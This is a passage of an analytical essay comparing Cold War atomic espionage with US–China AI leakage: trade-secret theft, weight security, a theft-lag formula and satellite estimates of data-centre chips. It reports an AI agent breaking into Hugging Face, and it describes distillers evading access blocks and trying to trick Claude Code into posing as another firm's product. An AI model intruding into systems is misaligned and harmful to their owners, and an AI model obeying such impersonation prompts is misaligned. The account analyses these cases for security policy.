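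In October, the State Department nevertheless sanctioned five Chinese entities that it linked to him. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them as Zhisuan, the investment firm MiraclePlus and three partnerships connected with it.

The case is good evidence about access to American secrets but reveals little about Chinese intelligence. Nobody has shown that a Chinese service recruited Ding or told him what to take, the way the VPK told Soviet collectors. His lawyer told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). But while Google employed him, he negotiated with one Chinese company and founded another, and he still had the files about 19 months after he began copying them. He could reach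 them from any computer, so he didn't need a courier like Harry Gold, who carried Fuchs's papers out of New Mexico.

### Distillation by six Chinese firms

The largest transfers that the US government has alleged did not require anyone inside an American company. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA (the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity) published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It alleges that since at least late 2024, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have sent millions of requests to American models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and used the answers to train their own.

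American companies restrict access to their models from China, so the firms had to hide their identities. According to the agencies, they sent requests through intermediaries called "transfer stations" and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. The firms also spread requests over several providers and switched automatically when one blocked them. They particularly wanted the models' written reasoning, because another model can learn more from the steps to an answer than from the answer alone. MiniMax also tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into acting as if it were a MiniMax product.

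Distillation through transfer stations resembles the Soviet trade in embargoed machines more than the recruitment of agents. Richard Mueller used dummy companies to buy American computers for the Soviet Union, and the transfer stations likewise disguise a forbidden customer as a permitted one. American openness in this case means that the companies sell to the public. Ending all sales would stop distillation, but it would also put the companies out of business.

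The agencies also called distillation the "critical core" of the six firms' work on AI, which they inferred from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. That is weak evidence, because the number of requests a firm sends does not show how much the answers contributed to its model.

Some of the details are also inconsistent. The agencies state that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. The claim cannot be right as written, though the agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that Moonshot could have used without a proxy.

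The agencies also wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, which is a much weaker charge than saying it ordered them. The firms had sufficient commercial reasons to run the campaigns without government orders. The agencies believe that distillation makes training an advanced model much faster and cheaper.

Anthropic published its own figures the same month. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reports by Bloomberg and Gizmodo, Moonshot sent Claude over 23 million requests between May and July 2026, and DeepSeek sent 12.1 million in 14 days of July, or about 860,000 a day. These figures make the scale of the campaigns more believable, though Anthropic competes with both firms.

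According to Anthropic, the firms also gave away information in their requests, by copying into Claude conversations between their own models and users that included names, email addresses and company information. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, summoned the heads of several laboratories and began examining whether Moonshot and DeepSeek had exposed confidential data to a foreign model. The requests would have been useful to an intelligence service that wanted to know what people ask Chinese AI systems.

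The American agencies advised companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. Altering responses is much like the 1982 plan to feed faulty chips to the KGB. The agencies report that distillers test the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures.

### Whether anyone has stolen model weights

Stolen weights would be worth more to a rival than distilled answers, because they are the finished model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Ding took engineering documents, and the six firms in the September advisory took outputs, so neither case contradicts that finding. Other cases may have come to light since.

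The lack of a public case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, or may notice and keep quiet. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology. The company told its employees and board that April but did not tell the public, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). The hacker apparently acted alone, without government backing, and is not thought to have got any training data or algorithms. Still, outsiders learned of the breach only in 2024, and the Americans took even longer to learn about Fuchs.

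Security varies a good deal between companies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have promised to protect their weights against criminal gangs and their own staff, while others have made no public promise. Research cited in the report suggests that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, which in practice are states.

### American laboratories hire from the intelligence services

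In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. *Espionage Comes For AI* (Bhutia, 2026) reports the arrest of an OpenAI employee accused of planting it. The case reportedly has connections to Saudi Arabia rather than China. Several former employees were not surprised. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said staff had raised concerns about the company's security before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022. American officials were similarly uninterested when Weiss warned them about technology theft in the early 1970s.

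The companies now take espionage more seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation published in November. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and a former FBI officer with almost 24 years' service runs its corporate security. A retired general who once led the NSA sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its own employees. Meta's laboratory for the most advanced AI has a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

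Anthropic also told investors that people using false identities had applied to it for jobs and that it expected more of them. It warned that states and competitors might pressure staff after they joined. Most of the wartime atomic spies reached the Manhattan Project by luck, so an intelligence service that can plant its own applicants in a laboratory would have an advantage the KGB mostly lacked.

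These measures make the laboratories more closed but have little effect on the openness of the country around them, a weakness Los Alamos also had. Employees still go home after work, travel abroad and move to competitors, and foreign investors and engineers can meet them at conferences.

### China's controls on travel

China has gone further in controlling people. Border rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 let the authorities stop citizens from leaving the country if they violate technology import or export regulations in a way that endangers "industrial or technological security". Citizens who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security can be barred from leaving again for six months to three years after they return. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) links the rules partly to officials' worry about losing technology as China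 competes with the United States in AI.

The Cyberspace Administration said the rules were not aimed at ordinary travellers. Critics worry about how much room they leave for interpretation. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told the news agency AFP that the offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders will learn how China uses the powers only once there are cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

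The border rules apply, at least on paper, to people who have broken the law, but a less formal system reportedly covers leading AI specialists who have done nothing wrong. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, as summarized by InternetUA, the authorities have restricted foreign travel by top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since early 2026. By late September they had extended the restrictions to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip-making executives, who now need Beijing's permission for even a short trip abroad. Officials plan to add more people to the list.

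Popov, Penkovsky and Pasechnik all met Western officials while abroad on official business, and if these reports are right, China is closing that route. Chinese engineers who cannot travel have fewer chances to meet a foreign intelligence officer safely, and those who do travel are less likely to stay abroad if their families have to remain at home.

The immediate aim may have more to do with business than with espionage. Chinese officials became more concerned after Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Singapore-based AI start-up with Chinese roots. In April 2026 China forced Meta to abandon the $2 billion deal. The founders had moved a Chinese company's work to a country where an American firm could buy it, but Manus had not secretly leaked anything.

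The controls are still much narrower than those on Soviet closed cities, whose ordinary residents at first needed permission to leave town. They may drive away some of the people they are meant to keep. Bloomberg suggested that specialists with international ambitions may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. Those who want to leave would do best to go before they are important enough to be on the list. Harrison found that Soviet secrecy made the state's own work harder, and China's controls could similarly hurt its laboratories if talented people leave.

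### What Chinese firms publish

China restricts its engineers' travel but lets its companies give away many of their models. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI have all published weights, so foreigners can run their models without asking the firms or paying them. DeepSeek also published a technical report on V3 that gave its training cost as $5.6 million. The American agencies call this figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Like the published Soviet defence budget, such a figure can mislead outsiders, but they can at least test the models whose weights are published.

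Leading American firms sell access to their best models but mostly keep the weights secret. They release the weights of some smaller models, such as GPT-oss-20b. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that closed models are on average more capable than open-weight ones, so the American firms have more to lose by publishing their weights.

One American company has already relied on this Chinese openness in an emergency. In July 2026 an AI agent, later identified as OpenAI's, broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* reports that the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.AI had released in Beijing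 a month earlier. It ran the model on its own computers so that none of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials would be sent outside the company, according to a passage quoted under Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

Two months later, the American agencies named Z.AI as one of the six distillers. If they are right that Z.AI was training on answers from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026, some of the ability it gave away may have come from OpenAI.

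China can publish its models and still protect much of the knowledge needed to build them by keeping their makers at home. Someone who downloads a model can use and modify it, but can't learn from the weights how the developer chose the training data, which experiments failed or how the engineers would build the next version. A technical report covers part of this, and the engineers know the rest. Soviet physicists wanted that kind of practical knowledge from Los Alamos, and the National Academies panel was more concerned about it than about published papers.

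Publishing also serves Chinese policy. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that analysts see publishing partly as a way to spread Chinese technology and influence technical standards abroad. Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, criticized foreign "closed-source ecosystems" and called AI an "international public good". But companies must still register public AI services and put them through a government security review before launch. Chinese firms therefore publish with the state's permission, which the state could withdraw if they took the lead and had more worth protecting.

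### Computer intrusion and Chinese accusations

Computer intrusion lets a foreign service steal secrets from a closed country without recruiting anyone there. A ban on foreign travel doesn't prevent it, because the intruder only needs a weakness in a network. Intruders can also copy internal documents, which aerial cameras never could. For an American service that cannot easily meet Chinese engineers, intrusion is probably the closest substitute for an agent inside. The best-known public cases, however, are of Chinese intrusion into American networks. Insurance Journal (2025) recounts that around the end of 2024 American officials accused Chinese state hackers of breaking into the Treasury, including senior officials' computers, and into nine telecommunications firms. American intrusions into China are harder to see, since a successful one into a Chinese laboratory would probably stay secret.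 Chen evidently thinks the danger is growing. In September 2026 he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find and exploit software flaws, though he did not allege that anyone had used either model against China. Chinese state secrets do sometimes get out. Martin's outlet, Recorded Future News, had earlier reported on leaked documents that appeared to describe a state-backed system for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries.

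AFP reported in September that China and the United States had each accused the other in recent months of stealing the capabilities of its AI models, but it named no Chinese company as a victim. Chen listed espionage, data leaks, American export controls and alleged monopolies among his main concerns. These complaints are much less specific than the American advisory, which makes them hard to assess. Chinese firms have also made some kinds of theft unnecessary by releasing models openly. Z.AI's licence for GLM-5.2, for example, allows anyone, including American companies, to copy, change and sell the model. A serious accusation of theft would have to involve an intrusion, an unpublished model or methods that only the developers know.

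### Where the labels fit

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| People who know the secrets | Can usually travel, change jobs and work beside foreign colleagues | Leading staff, and some relatives, reportedly need permission to go abroad |
| Finished models | The best are for sale, with the weights kept secret | Many are free to download |
| Methods of building them | Leading firms keep the most valuable ones secret | Firms publish some, and the state tries to keep the people who know the rest |
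| Watching insiders | Mostly the company's job, with the FBI investigating suspected crimes | The state decides who may travel, and the companies are subject to its security controls |

The Cold War labels "open" and "closed" fit best when applied to the movement of people. The United States is much more open than China here, and the difference probably grew in 2026. An American engineer who is offered a job by a Chinese company can fly out to discuss it, but a senior DeepSeek engineer with a similar offer from an American company may be unable to leave China. China is still more open than the Soviet Union was, since its companies trade all over the world and most of its citizens can travel abroad.

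China is the more closed society, but it is more open than the United States with finished AI models. An American who wants to study one of DeepSeek's published models can download it. A Chinese engineer who wants to study Claude has to get around Anthropic's restrictions, and even then sees only its answers. This has no close parallel in the Cold War, when the Soviet Union was behind and did not give its best designs to the United States.

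This reversal applies to companies, not societies. OpenAI keeps its weights secret because they are valuable, though American law generally leaves it free to publish them. An open society can contain very secretive firms, just as the United States contained the secret wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. In China, companies publish a great deal, but the government increasingly controls where their engineers can go.

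## What the precedent predicts about stolen AI technology

The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb but still needed four years to test its own, mainly because it had no plutonium. Someone who copied the weights of an AI model would have the finished product and could use it as soon as they had the chips to run it. The one to two years that atomic espionage probably saved are therefore a poor guide to how much time a stolen model would save.

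### Copying a bomb and copying a model

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner compares stealing model weights to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. The comparison is fair, because weights are the product rather than plans for it, and the thief can copy them again with almost no effort.

The file can run to terabytes, however, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. A laboratory can make this harder by limiting how fast data leaves its computers, but this does not stop an employee who remembers how a method works from passing it on.

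A thief must then check that the copy works. Soviet physicists could not fully test the American design without building a bomb. Someone who copies an AI model can test it by running it, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, does legally with Chinese models. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the published weights, ran them on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's test scores to check that the model was running correctly.

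CAISI also had Z.AI's recommended settings, which a thief might lack. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.AI suggested for mathematics tests, scores fell by 5 to 10%. A thief might need weeks, but probably not years, to find such settings by trial and error.

Chips now play the role that plutonium did in the 1940s, except that a country may already own them. A copied model also loses most of its value once the thief's own engineers can build one as good, whereas the Soviet copy of a 1945 bomb could still destroy a city in 1949.

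Algorithmic secrets are easier to carry. Aschenbrenner reports that employees of trading firms told him they could give away their firm's whole advantage in an hour of conversation, and he thinks many AI secrets could be passed on as quickly. Fuchs's figure for how often plutonium nuclei split on their own was a secret of this kind. But a thief still has to train a new model with the stolen method, which takes chips, data and months of work.

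Practical skill is the hardest to steal. An experienced researcher can often tell which experiments are worth running, but may be unable to write down how they know. The surest way to get this skill is to hire the researcher. Soviet officials made little use of Koval and Seborer after the two left America, partly because the officials did not fully trust them. A Chinese company that hires an engineer from California has less reason for suspicion and can judge the engineer by results.

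| What the thief takes | How much there is to carry | What the thief still needs | How fast it loses value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb drawings | Thousands of pages | Plutonium, factories and a test | Slowly |
| Model weights | Terabytes | Chips and the right settings | Within months |
| Algorithmic secrets | Sometimes an hour's conversation | Chips, data and a new training run | When rivals find the same method |
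| Practical skill | Nothing that fits in a file | The person who has it | As methods change |

### How theft shortens a lead

A simple formula shows how these differences affect a lead. It is an illustration, not a forecast:

Expected lag = (1 − p)G + p × min(G, d)

- G is the follower's lag without theft.
- p is the chance that a theft succeeds.
- d is the delay before the thief can use what was taken.
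- min(G, d) is the smaller of G and d, because a thief who could build the same thing sooner gains nothing by stealing it.

Suppose G is 8 months and d is 2 months. The first figure is close to recent estimates for China. The second is a guess, though *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, also puts China two months behind after it steals an American model, according to a reply to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*.

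| Chance of theft (p) | Expected lag in months |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 2 |

Suppose p is 0.5 for theft from a more open country and 0.1 for theft from a more closed one. With the same 8-month lead, the open country would keep an average of 5 months and the closed country 7.4, though in any one case the follower is either 8 months behind or 2. Each increase of ten percentage points in p shortens the average lead by 0.6 months. As p approaches 1, the average lead shrinks towards d, but it cannot fall below d however good the spies are.

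For the atomic bomb, p is 1 because the theft succeeded, so the Soviet lag was d, or 49 months. On the common estimate, the lag without spying, G, would have been 61 to 73 months. Even a certain theft removed only a fifth to a third of the lag, because d was nearly as long as G. In the AI example, a certain theft would remove three-quarters of it. Zeiss's one-megabit chip is at the other extreme. East Germany had the samples and documents but never managed mass production, so d for mass production was longer than the time the country had left.

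The formula covers only one attempt, and a determined intelligence service will try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of six succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. The closed country's expected lead then falls to 5.2 months, almost the same as the open country's after one attempt. Real attempts are not independent, because a defence that stops one may stop them all, but repeated attempts can still offset much of the benefit of tighter security.

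A single theft also gives only a temporary advantage. The thief can use the stolen model from month 2, and the thief's own engineers have built an equally good one by month 8, so the advantage lasts six months. To stay only two months behind, the thief would have to steal every new model. The KGB could use the same agents for years, but an intruder who loses access to a network may have to start again.

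A shortage of chips makes d longer. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in computing power at about nine to one. If both countries had the same model, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. A Chinese intelligence service could probably find enough chips to run a stolen model for its own analysts immediately, but not enough to supply the whole economy. So d would be short for a few users and much longer for everyone else.

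### The gap between American and Chinese models

The 8-month figure comes from CAISI (2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. CAISI treated AI models like students taking an exam, giving each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that gives 50% when ability and difficulty are equal and rises towards 100% as ability increasingly exceeds difficulty. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests. The American model with the same ability as DeepSeek's was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

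DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and GPT-5.5, then the best American model CAISI had tested, scored 1,260. Every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 performed as well as American models only two months older. CAISI's result is more trustworthy, because CAISI chose its tests before it saw the scores and kept some private so that no developer could train a model on them. On one private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public set of science questions, the scores were 90% and 96%.

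Epoch AI, an independent research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 as level with GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. The gap looks smaller by other measures. According to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the difference in performance at 2.7%, but a difference in test scores doesn't measure how many months a follower needs to catch up.

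In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models at designing the visible parts of websites and apps, which led to headlines such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But a week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 hacking tasks based on real flaws in a web browser. The best American models did so in 20 on average. An intelligence service would care more about hacking than web design, so it may still have good reason to steal a model when the general gap looks small.

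G is the lag without theft, and none of these figures measures it because Chinese developers already use American technology. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese firms could do with their own chips, people and data from what they owe to smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and returning engineers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

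If the 8-month lag already reflects leakage, the formula can be solved for G, the lag without leakage. With d at 2 months, G is 14 months if p is 0.5 and less than 9 months if p is 0.1. Nobody knows which value of p is closer to the truth, so it is unclear how much of the American lead has already been lost to leakage.

### Are the laboratories giving away the lead?

Aschenbrenner warned in 2024 that American laboratories were handing their most important secrets to China. He wrote that thousands of people had access to these secrets with almost no background checks, and that a Chinese laboratory could offer any of those people $100 million to move. He expected key breakthroughs to leak within 12 to 24 months unless security improved. His worst case was the theft of a model that could do AI research, because the thief could use it to build its successors and would no longer fall behind as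 the stolen copy aged.

He cares about the size of the lead mainly because of safety. In his view, a lead of one or two years would let the United States slow down to deal with dangerous systems, while a lead of one or two months would force it into a race.

The gap had not collapsed by 2026, when Chinese models were still six to eight months behind. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already downloading all American AI research and code every night. If so, p would be close to 1, and Chinese models should be only about d behind. Since the actual gap was larger, either the thefts were much less complete than Andreessen thought, or Chinese firms lacked the chips to use the stolen technology quickly.

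A third possibility is that Chinese intelligence has stolen models and not shared them with companies. Kurchatov hid the source of his information from most of his own colleagues. A Chinese firm that released a stolen model under its own name would take a larger risk, since the model's American owner could examine it. Published Chinese models are therefore better evidence of what the firms have than of what the state has.

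Aschenbrenner also expected laboratories that could keep their secrets to be years ahead. Since 2023, the American lead has been at most 14 months by Epoch AI's measure. He could attribute this to leaked secrets, but Chinese engineers may instead have found many of the same methods on their own, just as Soviet physicists worked out the critical mass of uranium for themselves in 1941.

Aschenbrenner's estimate of what the secrets are worth looks too high for an eight-month lead. He considered them equivalent to having at least ten times as much computing power, on the basis that better methods make training about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes about two years, and eight months of progress is equivalent to about twice as much computing power. That is useful but small compared with a ninefold American advantage in computing. A breakthrough that no amount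 of computing could replace would be worth much more, and he expected some of those.

### A narrower lesson from the atomic spies

The atomic case supports a more limited claim than his. Espionage sped up a programme that Soviet physicists could have finished on their own a few years later. China's AI companies are at least as well prepared to use what they take as those physicists were. Glitz and Meyersson found that stolen technology helped most in East German industries that were already close to their Western counterparts, and China's AI industry is already close to America's.

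How much spies can help also depends on how AI improves. If models get better mainly because companies spend more on chips and data, using well-known methods, no single idea is worth as much as the implosion design was. If progress depends on a few unpublished discoveries, one employee who leaked them could save a rival a year. A stolen idea can also be wrong, as Fuchs's account of the hydrogen bomb was, although an AI developer can usually test the idea on a small model before committing many chips to it.

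A small gain in time can still matter a great deal. Having the bomb sooner helped persuade Stalin to approve the invasion of South Korea. A stolen model that gave a government better hacking tools for six months could similarly affect a crisis, even if the advantage then disappeared.

No ideology now attracts volunteers to spy for China the way communism did for the Soviet Union in the 1940s. Money and national loyalty are likelier motives. The penalties for stealing from private industry are also lighter, as Ding's short prison sentence suggests. Some engineers believe that software should be free for everyone, which could lead one of them to publish a model's weights rather than sell them.

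Attempts to keep out spies can backfire. In the 1950s the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer, because it suspected him of communist sympathies, though it never proved he was a spy. He went on to build missiles for China. Treating all Chinese researchers as suspects today could likewise drive some of them to China, along with the practical skill that is hardest for spies to steal.

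### What it would take to keep a state out

AI Frontiers describes five security levels that researchers at RAND have set out for advanced models. They range from SL1, which should stop amateur hackers, to SL5, which should stop the best state intelligence services. These services have a thousand or more people who can bribe staff, tamper with hardware before delivery and work on one target for years. They could also learn something about a model by measuring the electricity used by the computers running it.

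SL5 would require data centres with no connection to the outside world, like the sealed rooms where American officials read secret documents. Guards would control entry, and specialists would inspect the equipment for hidden faults. Staff would undergo long background checks and constant monitoring, and no one could handle the most sensitive data alone. If that last rule had covered the documents Ding copied, he might have needed an accomplice.

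The RAND report's lead author, Sella Nevo, says that most employees would not have to work this way, because few need to read the weights of the best model. A similar restriction at Los Alamos would have limited what Fuchs learned, but it might also have slowed work on the bomb. Vetting would also be harder than it was in the 1940s. By some counts, nearly half of the top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and investigators may be unable to check many of their backgrounds.

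Sarov is probably the nearest Cold War equivalent of SL5, and the West is not known to have had an agent there. Less isolated institutes had trouble enforcing even simple rules, such as the building-pass rule that briefly stopped Tolkachev from taking documents home. A private company whose engineers can leave for a competitor would find strict rules even harder to maintain.

Selling access to a model also makes it harder to protect. Nevo says there is no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody can extract its weights, and researchers have already reconstructed parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it questions. The US Navy could use the F-18's radar without letting the public send it signals, but an AI company makes money by letting outsiders use its models.

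Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, points out that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve in months. He would reserve military-style protection for the most dangerous models and leave low-risk ones alone. This is more practical than guarding every model, as long as someone can tell in advance which are dangerous. The Army built Los Alamos within months, but the laboratory's main vulnerability was its own staff.

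Aschenbrenner concedes that strict security might slow research by 10% but thinks the country would still be better off. The formula roughly supports this. A 10% slowdown sets the leader back about 1.2 months a year, while cutting p from 0.5 to 0.1 saves 2.4 months. The security would therefore be worth the slowdown for two years against a single theft, and indefinitely against a theft every year. But secret paperwork burdened Soviet officials, which is a reason to doubt that the slowdown would stay at 10%.

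Perfect security may not even be desirable. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that rivals can deter each other by threatening sabotage only if each can see into the other's projects.

### Whether published models make theft matter less

Stealing a model makes little sense if an equally good one is free. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Any country with enough chips can run them, so its G is effectively at most 4 months. If d is still 2, the expected lag is 3 months when p is 0.5 and 3.8 when p is 0.1. The difference between an open and a closed target shrinks from 2.4 months to 0.8.

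The same publications can also make stolen material easier to use, as the Smyth Report did. An engineer who has spent a year running and modifying DeepSeek's published models would need less time to get a stolen American model working, which lowers d. Freely available material also rarely includes the best technology. Most of the items Soviet evaluators rated highest were under some form of government control.

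Published Chinese models may also depend on leakage, though they are supposed to make it unnecessary. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, partly because American firms had become better at blocking distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A new American rule on overseas data centres could delay the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing.

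East German industries that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents, and cutting off a supply of outside technology can lead to more innovation. While GLM-5.5 was late, Z.AI released GLM-5.4 and said the model's new design lets it match models about three or four times its size. If such improvements make up for the lost distillation, free models will stay close to the best ones and stolen weights will add little. Otherwise the gap will widen, and Chinese intelligence will gain more from a successful theft.

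## What the precedent predicts about knowing a rival's progress

In the 1950s the United States used cameras to make up for its lack of agents. It may have to do so again, since American officers have few safe ways to meet the Chinese AI engineers whom Beijing reportedly keeps in the country. This approach suits AI better than it suited biological weapons, because the best models need enormous buildings full of chips. Satellite images are also sold commercially, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. In the sharpest commercial images, each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground or less, which is far finer detail than the first CORONA film showed.

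### Counting chips from outside the building

A chip turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat, and AI chips stand so close together that most of the cooling equipment has to go on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI uses this to estimate what a data centre contains. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts first look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. They count the cooling units and their fans and use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to judge how much heat each unit can remove. Two formulas then lead from heat to chips:

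IT power = heat each unit can remove × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for other equipment)

IT power is the electricity available to the computers. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies, and the other overhead covers memory, networking and ordinary processors.

Photographs don't show what kind of chip is inside. Epoch AI usually infers this from records of which company bought which chips, assuming a chip goes into use about three months after sale. To compare different chips, it converts them into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

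The heat estimate can be very good. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated that they could remove 210.5 megawatts of heat. The water flow recorded in a permit implied about 212 megawatts. American companies need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, so analysts can often check an image against paperwork. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, analysts had six sources, which put each building's total power between 139 and 190 megawatts.

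Other estimates have gone badly wrong. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook one kind of cooling unit for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI believes that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. That may be optimistic, because it tests its model partly on figures it adjusted the model to fit. It also estimates that its list covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, partly because small sites are easy to miss.

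Even so, a satellite image can be more reliable than an owner's announcement. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling at the site.

### The estimate for Horinger

Colossus 2, in Tennessee, is now the largest AI data centre in the world. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has one of China's largest at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the Horinger centre's computing capacity at about 7% of Colossus 2's.

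The Horinger campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye left one zone out of their estimate because it has few cooling towers. They calculated that the cooling on four buildings in the other zones could support 286 megawatts of IT power. Three of the four appeared to be running. In some images the cooling fans had coloured ghosts, because the satellite records different colours a moment apart and the blades had moved in between. One image showed water vapour above a cooling tower, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* also cites cars parked outside one building. For the fourth building, the analysts relied on a local government notice from September 2026, which implied that it was complete but not yet in use.

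Just over three-quarters of the racks in the area are reportedly occupied. At that occupancy, the three working buildings use about 170 megawatts. Cottier and Bye inferred from Huawei's sales that the buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100, so the site has roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 1.1 million at Colossus 2.

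The arithmetic is consistent, but the inference about chips is the weakest step. Cottier and Bye point out that Horinger would need only about 11% of the 910Cs sold, which is plausible. But that check uses the same sales estimates as the original calculation, so it would not reveal an error in them. The photographs would also look much the same if Horinger held smuggled Nvidia chips instead.

Their 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity, so their statement that Horinger has less than a tenth of that capacity is probably true but not certain. Even at the top of the range, the two sites would not be comparable. The American estimate of Soviet missile launchers in June 1961 was at least eight times too high, while this estimate is probably within a factor of about two.

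But one site is a poor guide to a whole country. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts another Chinese data centre at 123,000 H100-equivalents, about 50% more than Horinger, and names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as its user only as a guess.

Researchers estimate a country's total computing power by counting chips made, imported and installed. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* reports that estimates of China's total from supply and from demand both fell between 2.5 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Smuggling makes such totals less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The top figure would be more than half of ChinaTalk's total.

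Analysts can limit the uncertainty by finding an ingredient that every AI chip needs, much as Western intelligence used calcium to estimate Soviet uranium production. High-bandwidth memory, which China struggles to make, is a good candidate. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

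### What the count misses

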